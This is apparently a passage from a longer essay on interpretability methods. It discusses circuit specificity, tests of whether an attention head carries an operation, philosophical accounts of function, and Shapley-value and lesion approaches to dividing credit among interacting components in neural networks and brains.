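In interpretability research, a circuit is a small set of components that together account for a behaviour. Researchers usually check that the behaviour gets worse when they remove the circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) also tested for specificity by checking whether removing another task's circuit would do just as much harm.

They used six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, finding an object's colour in a passage, and easy and hard science questions. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, they estimated how much patching each component would change the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components that made this list on at least half of 1,000 prompts. They then zeroed the circuit and measured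 the model's accuracy on 200 new prompts. For each task,

specificity gap = loss of accuracy without the task's own circuit − average loss without another task's circuit.

If removing the addition circuit lowered a model's score on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing the other circuits lowered it by an average of 59, the gap would be 1 point. Li and Subramani used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to estimate the effects of patching, and repeated the removals with mean ablation.

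| Parts that make up the circuits | Removal | Gap with EAP-IG (points) | Gap with RelP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | zero | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | mean | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| Individual MLP neurons | zero | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Individual MLP neurons | mean | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Under EAP-IG, the circuits of heads and whole MLPs were almost entirely unspecific, but they clearly mattered. On average, the model lost 56% more of its original accuracy when one was removed than when a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs was removed. A researcher who had studied only addition would have had good evidence for an addition circuit. Under RelP, the figure was only 11%. Those circuits were barely more important than random sets, so their small gap is less surprising. Nearly all of that gap came from the two Gemma models.

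The circuits were unspecific largely because they shared components. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, 14 of them MLPs. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. The shared components resemble the transistors whose removal stopped all three games. Earlier researchers had found that pairs of similar tasks had overlapping circuits, and inferred that the model used the same algorithm for both. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, so a shared component may just be one that every task needs.

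Addition was a partial exception. Without the components in its circuit that did not belong to another task's circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

Neuron-level circuits were much more specific but varied from prompt to prompt. Under EAP-IG, the task's circuit typically covered 89% of the heads and MLPs that mattered on a single prompt, but only 4% of the neurons. The neurons that do recur may reflect the format of a task more than how the model solves it. For the sentences about two people, removing the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same in one model with sparse-autoencoder features. Removing the 256 features that recurred across these sentences did not change accuracy, whereas removing the features that mattered most for each sentence made the right name far less likely. They concluded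 that the recurring features encoded the template and that the features that identified the name differed between sentences.

The circuits also depended heavily on the method used to find them. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical), the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks scored 0.56 on average, while the circuits EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task scored only 0.23. Models larger than 4 billion parameters might have more distinct circuits, and Li and Subramani did not test tasks that require several steps of writing.

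### Needed, readable and repairable

A component could be needed for only one task and still contribute something quite general to it, so specificity doesn't settle what the component does. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) separates four findings that researchers often conflate: (1) removing an attention head harms the behaviour; (2) a probe can read task information from the head's output; (3) restoring the head's normal output on the same prompt repairs the harm; and (4) copying the head's output into a different prompt makes the model carry out the computation that the original prompt specified.

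An attention head could pass the tests of removal, reading and repair without controlling whether the network adds or subtracts. Suppose its output is 5.1 on addition prompts and 4.9 on subtraction prompts, and the rest of the network works the same way for any value above 3. Setting the output to zero makes the network fail, a probe can use the output to tell addition from subtraction perfectly, and restoring the output repairs the damage. But replacing 4.9 with 5.1 on a subtraction prompt changes nothing, because both values are above 3.

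Quirke searched three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for heads that pass all four tests. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, and calculations with dates or clock times. The most instructive case is Qwen2.5-7B on clock problems, such as finding the time a given number of hours before or after another time.

Zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, typically cutting its probability to about 15% of its former value. The largest drop on any other kind of prompt was 0.486, so the heads were fairly specific. Across Qwen's selected sets of heads, a probe could identify the kind of prompt with 77% to 91% accuracy. Restoring the leading head's normal output at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the ablation damage, while restoring it at the answer repaired only 6%, so the head had its effect while the model was processing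 the question. These results fit a head that signals whether to add or subtract.

Quirke then copied that head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. The corresponding rise was 1.338 when he copied the output between two prompts that asked for the same operation, so the first result does not show that the copy transferred addition. Other candidate answers also became more likely, including ones in an impossible format, so the head's output seemed to carry general information about the prompt it came from.

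The result was even clearer for a head that a Llama model needed for questions about digits. Restoring its output at the prompt repaired all the damage, but copying its output to another prompt changed the log-probability of the source answer by just 0.001. In Qwen, a head that seemed important for arithmetic acted almost entirely while the model was producing the answer. "Arithmetic head" would also have been a poor name for it because removing the selected arithmetic heads caused about as many wrong answers on other kinds of prompt, mostly clock problems, as on arithmetic.

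None of the heads Quirke tested passed all four tests, but he ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type, with 25 prompts of each type. He tested only attention heads, so MLPs or directions in the residual stream might still carry an operation from one prompt to another.

It is also uncertain whether his test would have detected a transferable operation. He checked this with a function vector, a direction that summarises a task from examples. Adding the vector to a prompt that left the task unclear raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but it had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task. The clock problems were of this harder kind because they stated the operation. In a tiny network trained to add and subtract, a related intervention did override the stated operation, but in only one of three training runs. The failures of transfer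 are therefore a good reason to withhold the label "addition head", but much weaker evidence that no such head exists.

### What counts as a function

Part of the difficulty is that "function" has several meanings. The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is whatever it can do that helps to explain what the larger system can do. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, uses a version of this account for experiments on brain circuits. On this account, the resistor's function is to limit amplification, which helps to explain how the radio plays at a steady volume. If someone chose to explain the radio's silence between stations instead, the resistor's function in that explanation would still be to limit amplification.

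Genon and colleagues draw a similar distinction for brain regions. A behavioural function is a psychological label such as "episodic memory", and an operation-function is the computation that a region contributes to many behaviours. Researchers have linked the hippocampus to remembering events, detecting novelty, navigation, imagining scenes and creative thinking. Genon and colleagues suspect that most of these labels reflect a common operation that nobody observes directly. Most studies start from one task and look for its region, but they would start from the region and compare all the tasks that involve it. Similarly, someone who compared all the programs that need a group of transistors would have a better chance of recognising that they form an adder.

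On selected-effect accounts, which Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed, a part's function also depends on its history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce. The sound can help a doctor make a diagnosis, which could give it a function on Cummins's account, but it is not why hearts exist. Selected-effect accounts make malfunction easy to define, but they also make functions harder to establish by ablation, which shows what a part does now but not why it is there. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to a selected effect would be what a component did during training that caused it to be kept.

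Even on Cummins's less demanding account, an experiment can leave open which function a component performs. Mace discusses one in which researchers labelled cells in the dentate gyrus that were active while mice were in one place. They then reactivated those cells while shocking the mice somewhere else. When the mice returned to the first place, where they had not been shocked, they froze in fear. The researchers concluded that the cells stored a memory of that place. Mace counts at least six functions that fit this result. The cells might store the whole memory, store part of it, or act as an index to a memory stored in the cortex. They might also keep similar memories apart, complete a memory from a fragment, or merely influence other areas that do these things.

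Researchers can narrow the list by changing when they intervene and which task they give the animal. In a 2017 experiment that Mace describes, Bernier and colleagues silenced the dentate gyrus during training and found that mice needed it to acquire the fear, but mice could still remember the fear when the region was silenced later. In a new place that was similar but harmless, mice with a silenced dentate gyrus froze more than normal mice, which suggests that the region helps to tell places apart. Mace adds that a full answer would require knowing what the neighbouring parts of the circuit do and holding them steady, which neuroscientists can't yet do. In an artificial network, researchers can at least hold the neighbouring parts steady.

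### Changing the part and changing the whole

In 2007, Carl Craver proposed a criterion for the narrower question of whether a part belongs to the mechanism behind an activity. A part belongs if changing what it does changes the activity of the whole, and changing the activity of the whole changes what the part does. He called this mutual manipulability. Damaging a rat's hippocampus makes it worse at finding its way, and putting a rat in a maze makes cells in its hippocampus fire, so the hippocampus meets the criterion. The criterion also helps exclude parts that are needed only as background. People can't recognise words if their hearts stop, but giving them words to recognise has little effect on their hearts. The separation is imperfect, because an exciting word might make the heart beat faster.

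A backup can hide the effect of removing a part. Craver allowed for this by treating mutual manipulability as sufficient, but not necessary, to show that a part belongs to a mechanism. He ruled a part out only if changing it doesn't affect the behavior of the whole and changing that behavior doesn't affect the part. This leaves cases undecided when the effect runs in only one direction. For example, a boiler's lamp and a pump with a perfect backup may both turn on when the heating starts, yet removing either one doesn't affect the heating. The criterion can't distinguish the lamp from the pump until someone also disables the backup.

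Mark Couch suggested in 2011 that Mackie's INUS conditions could define the relevant parts instead, so that a part is relevant if it is indispensable to some set that is sufficient for the activity. This definition excludes the lamp and includes the pump, even if the heating continues when the pump stops. The drawback is that it also includes a backup that could heat the house but has never run.

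Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter raised a deeper objection in 2016. Craver had borrowed his idea of an intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation, where a clean intervention on one thing affects another only through the first. But a whole is made of its parts, so any intervention on the whole also changes some of the parts directly. Heating a house, for example, consists of the boiler burning, the pump turning and the water flowing, and nobody can change the heating without changing at least one of these. Such an intervention is "fat-handed" in Woodward's terms, and it can't provide the clean test that Craver's criterion seemed to require.

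Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 that experimenters change the input to the whole rather than intervene on the whole in this sense. In one experiment, they put the rat in the maze, record from the hippocampus and watch where the rat goes. In another, they change the hippocampus and again watch where the rat goes. Together, these ordinary causal experiments can show that the hippocampus lies on a causal path between the input and the behaviour, which is what the three now mean by belonging to a mechanism.

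The reply describes laboratory practice well and avoids the problem of changing a whole without changing its parts. But the two experiments have to involve the same change in the part. Suppose an input raises a component's activity from 1 to 2, and a researcher alters the behaviour by forcing the activity up to 50. Both experiments have succeeded, yet the rise from 1 to 2 may have no effect on the behaviour. Activation patching avoids this mismatch because it copies a value that an input actually produced. It still needs a control, as Quirke's clock problems show, before a researcher can say what information the value carried.

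We also learn little about what a component does from knowing that it lies on the path from input to output. The 14 MLPs that Li and Subramani found in every circuit probably lie on the path from question to answer for both addition and science questions, just as an adder lies on the path for any game that uses it. They are part of all those mechanisms, but what they do in any of them is still unknown.

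## How can credit be divided among components that combine or substitute?

Researchers often want to know how much of a behaviour each component accounts for. They can't find out by removing components one at a time and adding up the damage. If a torch needs both of its batteries, removing either one puts out the light, so the two removals seem to account for 200% of it. If either of two lamps in a room is bright enough to read by, you can still read after removing just one, so the two removals seem to account for 0% of your ability to read.

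The size of this error is the interaction between the two components:

interaction = damage from removing both − damage from removing the first − damage from removing the second.

| | Remove the first | Remove the second | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are required (batteries) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Either is enough (lamps) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

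The effects of single removals can be added up only if the interaction is zero. The name-movers and their backups in GPT-2 small have a positive interaction, because removing both groups did more damage than the two separate removals combined.

Whether components interact depends on what the researcher measures. In the system whose components add 3, 2 and 2 to a total, removing a lowers the total by 3, removing b lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 5, so the interaction is zero. But if the researcher records only whether the total reaches 3.5, the result changes only when both are removed and the total falls to 2, so the interaction is +1.

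Groups larger than pairs also have interactions. At a threshold of 3.5, each of the three pairs has an interaction of +1, for a sum of 3, but removing all three components loses only one answer. The three-way interaction is therefore −2, which brings the total to 1.

### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players who earn them jointly. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, apply it to lesions. Imagine starting with every component removed and restoring them one at a time. A component's Shapley value is the improvement that follows its return, averaged over every possible order:

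Shapley value of i = (1/n!) Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of components, S is the set restored before i in a given order, v(S) is the system's performance with only S intact, and the sum runs over all n! orders.

The torch needs both batteries, so whichever is added second gets credit for all the light. Each battery is second in half of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/2. Either lamp is enough on its own, so whichever is added first gets all the credit, and each lamp's value is also 1/2. The Shapley value divides the credit fairly in both cases, but it doesn't show whether the components combine or substitute.

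Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, use a toy network that shows where the halves come from. Its output is

a + b − ab.

When the complete network outputs a + b − ab, setting a to zero lowers the output by a − ab, and setting b to zero lowers it by b − ab. Adding these two losses subtracts the shared term ab twice. Measuring each input alone gives a and b, which leaves the shared term out. The Shapley values, a − ab/2 and b − ab/2, each include half of the shared term, so they sum to the output.

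A component can affect the output and still have a Shapley value of zero. Suppose a is −1 and b is 2 in the toy network. Adding a raises the output from 2 to 3 when b is present, but lowers it from 0 to −1 when b is absent. The Shapley value of a is the average of these two effects, which is zero.

Averaging over the orders hides how a component's contribution depends on which components came before it, as the three-component system shows. At a threshold of 4.5, a completes the answer in the four orders where it comes second or third. When a comes first, the next component, either b or c, completes the answer.

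| Threshold | Answers lost by removing only a, only b, only c | Shapley values of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 3.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 4.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 5.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Component a has the same value at 2.5, where the system can do without it, as at 4.5, where it is necessary. The shares are also the same at 3.5, where any two components are enough, as at 5.5, where all three are required.

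The Shapley value is the only way to divide credit that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never makes a difference gets nothing, and if a researcher adds the scores on two tasks, each component's share of the combined score is the sum of its shares on the two tasks. These are good rules for dividing a total, but none of them requires the shares to show how the components work together.

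### Experiments with many lesions at once

Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, tested an early method on an artificial network of ten neurons that they had designed to mislead simpler ones. They gave each neuron a contribution and assumed that

performance = f(sum of the contributions of the intact neurons),

where f is a curve that never falls as the sum rises. They fitted the contributions and the curve to 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions. On 230 test combinations, predicted and actual performance had a correlation of 0.998. Single lesions had missed three neurons that could substitute for one another, and the correlation between activity and performance had given credit to a neuron that made no difference.

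The method also worked on three simulated agents whose networks had evolved to find food and navigate, with correlations above 0.99. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) developed the approach into functional contribution analysis, which predicted the results of multiple lesions in evolved agents significantly better than single lesions did.

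Because f never decreases in this formula, a neuron with a positive contribution can never do harm, whichever other neurons are missing. The Shapley value does not have this restriction. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced the Shapley value to lesion research as multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. They applied it to a model of the circuit that controls swimming in lampreys and to experiments that briefly cooled parts of cats' brains.

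Kaufman and colleagues then reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had used a laser to destroy pairs of sensory neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* and tested how well the worms found attractive chemicals. One pair, ASE, had the highest value for all four chemicals. Another pair, ASH, had a negative value, meaning that on average the worms did better without it. That fits later evidence that ASH helps worms avoid toxins.

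*Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* (Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues, 2008) compared the two approaches in a simulation of yeast metabolism with 619 genes. Single knockouts missed at least a third of the genes that contributed to growth, but the genes they found accounted for about 96% of the total credit. For some narrower tasks, such as making one particular ingredient of the cell, they found only 20% of the contributing genes, which accounted for 40% of the credit. Growth requires every ingredient, so many genes are essential for it, as each battery is for the torch, and single removals are good at finding essential components.

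The two approaches gave more sharply different results in a 19-neuron artificial network that Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved to play *Space Invaders* in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. Cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more harm than any other single lesion, but removing neuron 0 along with that connection and ten others did almost no harm.

Neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. One of its inputs excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Cutting only the self-connection makes the player freeze, cutting only the exciting input does no harm, and cutting both leaves play normal. The interaction between the two connections is strongly negative, as it is for the batteries. (Fakhar and Hilgetag use the opposite sign convention, as Kaufman and colleagues do, so they report this interaction as positive.) But here one connection prevents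 the harm that the other would do, so the sign of an interaction doesn't identify the mechanism. Fakhar and Hilgetag found this one by examining the activity of the neurons involved.

They conclude that single lesions gave a biased ranking, because neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of any neuron. But the intact network plays equally well without neuron 0, so that value must come almost entirely from networks in which other neurons were also missing. The Shapley value is correct as an average over networks with different sets of neurons, but the single lesion is the better guide to what the intact network would lose without neuron 0.

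Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to the language model Mixtral-8x7B. In each of its 32 layers, a router chooses which of eight sub-networks, called experts, process each token. They ranked all 256 experts by their Shapley values on simple arithmetic, then removed some and tested the model on school mathematics problems, of which it normally got about 65% right. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts cut accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked expert. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The ranking from simple arithmetic therefore carried over to harder problems.

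### Interactions hidden in patching scores

Activation patching can run in two directions. A researcher can corrupt a component by running the network on the original prompt and replacing the component's output with its output from an altered prompt. The researcher can also restore a component by running the network on the altered prompt and replacing the component's output with its output from the original prompt. Both methods are supposed to measure the component's importance, but their results match only if the component doesn't interact with the rest of the network.

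| | Loss from corrupting one part | Gain from restoring one part |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts are required (batteries) | 1 | 0 |
| Either part is enough (lamps) | 0 | 1 |

Taking one battery out of a working torch puts out the light, but putting one battery into an empty torch doesn't bring it back. With the lamps, taking one away leaves the light on, and adding one when there are none brings it back.

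Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the difference between the two scores is exactly an interaction. Let Y(rest, component) be the network's margin, with each part set to its original (o) or altered (a) state. Then

corrupting score = Y(o, o) − Y(o, a)

restoring score = Y(a, o) − Y(a, a).

The corrupting score minus the restoring score is the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it, with the sign reversed from the definition above.

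The team measured both scores in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. The altered prompts contained three different names, so no name was repeated. Restoring one of the name-mover heads raised the margin by 2.575, more than any other head, but corrupting it lowered the margin by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. Restoring the heads that help to detect the repeated name barely changed the margin, because they help only if later heads use their output, but corrupting them clearly lowered it. A researcher who used only one score would have overlooked one group or the other.

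The two scores can rank attention heads very differently. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, they agreed at 0.15 for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 medium and at 0.10 for a task about comparing years in GPT-2 XL. But they agreed at 0.996 in GPT-2 small when the altered prompt changed one word from singular to plural. This is because the interaction can be no larger than the product of three quantities: how far the alteration moves the component's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves. A small alteration keeps the first two small. It may also hide components. For example, if the alteration only swaps the two names, one name is still repeated, so the heads that detect repeated names still detect one.

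Groups of heads also interact. Corrupting the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, and corrupting the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Corrupting all 144 lowered it by 3.68, which is less than corrupting the circuit alone did. The interaction, meaning the joint drop minus the sum of the two separate drops, is about −2.5. The 118 heads help when the circuit is working but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted.

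These measurements also suggest that the eight "backup" heads behave in several different ways. Wang's team had described four of them as behaving much like name-movers, but three of those four had almost the same effect whether or not the name-movers were working, with interactions no larger than 0.02. The effect of a different backup head, L10.h2, grew most clearly, from 0.05 to 0.31. The effect of L10.h6, the candidate for a head that switches on, grew by 0.10. Another of the eight went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. However, these measurements replaced outputs with those from an altered prompt, which may give different results from the mean and zero ablation that earlier teams used.

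### More than one minimal set

Another way to assign credit is to look for the smallest set of components that can produce the behaviour, but there may be several such sets. At a threshold of 3.5, any two of a, b and c are enough. Yavuz likewise found more than one set of neurons that could flip an answer.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of "minimal". Suppose an answer is right if a total lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and three components contribute 1, +5 and −5. Removing any one of them makes the answer wrong, so the set counts as minimal in a search that removes one component at a time. Yet removing the +5 and the −5 together leaves a total of 1, which is right. A stricter standard requires that no group of components can be removed without making the answer wrong, but even that needn't produce the smallest set. At a threshold of 2.5, for example,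 b and c form a set from which neither can be removed, although a is enough alone.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the alternative explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They also searched for ways to assign each neuron in a sub-network a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity. They found an average of 535.8 such assignments per sub-network.

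The team also started from the explanation, taking two different algorithms for the task and searching for places in the network where the activity matched their steps, even under intervention. This did not single out one explanation, because they found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. None of the networks in their wider experiments had exactly one circuit interpretation. Larger networks generally had more interpretations, and networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer.

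The figure of 85 probably overstates the disagreement, because it counts every sub-network that works, and some of these may just be smaller working sub-networks with unnecessary parts added. Real language models also have to handle far more varied tasks than these networks did, which might rule out many alternatives. But the team found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and they report that choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one.

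A sub-network that works alone also isn't necessarily the one the intact network relies on. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which searches for sufficient circuits in simulated nervous systems, includes a similar caveat about animals. It also describes its circuits as the smallest found, which may not be the smallest possible.

Having several minimal sets is a problem only if you report just one of them as the answer. If adding a component never does harm, the complete list of minimal sets determines which combinations work. At 2.5 the list is "a; b with c", and at 4.5 it is "a with b; a with c". The lists distinguish these two cases, which have the same Shapley values.

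### The cost of testing every combination

Each component can be present or absent, so n components have

2ⁿ

combinations. Yavuz's 12 neurons had 4,096, which he could test. Twenty components have about a million, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³.

Knowing the complete wiring doesn't necessarily make the search easier. Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, prove that finding a circuit's vital neurons, or its minimal sufficient sets, is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method exists for the hardest of these problems. However, the proof relies on circuits that are just as hard to simulate, because they contain loops and can run for a very long time. One pass through a transformer is easy to simulate, so the proof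 doesn't directly apply to it.

Researchers usually estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. For n components, each order takes about n tests and gives one measurement per component. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 orders and found that more made little difference, though they used only 100 when they studied pairs. A thousand orders for 144 heads would take about 144,000 tests. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) reduces the work further with an algorithm that selects which neurons to keep sampling based on the results so far.

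Biologists can rarely run so many tests, so they train a statistical model on the combinations they have and use it to predict the rest. Kaufman and colleagues had results for 31 of the 256 possible combinations in the worm. Their model explained 65% to 80% of the variation in the results they held back, depending on the chemical. Stroke researchers can't choose their combinations, and *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* warns that dependencies within the data can bias the predictions and therefore the Shapley values.

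The Shapley method may still be better than the alternatives. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* tested it on artificial cases in which the researchers had chosen the one or two brain areas that mattered. Methods that examined one area at a time gave substantial credit to several areas even when only one mattered, presumably because lesions tend to damage neighbouring areas together. The Shapley method and a machine-learning method were considerably more accurate.

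Other shortcuts test only some combinations of components. Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's heads takes 10,296 double ablations but misses any backup that responds only when three heads are ablated together. Conditional co-ablation removes the whole set of primary heads first, so it can detect such a backup with one extra ablation per candidate, but the researcher has to know the primary set already.

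Liu and colleagues divide credit without removing any parts. They move gradually from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the actual input, and add up how strongly each path through the network passes on the change. Running on a laptop, their search found the strongest paths in a network with about 10²⁸ of them. The resulting shares always add up to the change in output, and in the toy network they equal the Shapley values. In general the two can differ, because the method follows a single route from the baseline to the input, whereas the Shapley value averages over every combination of missing parts.
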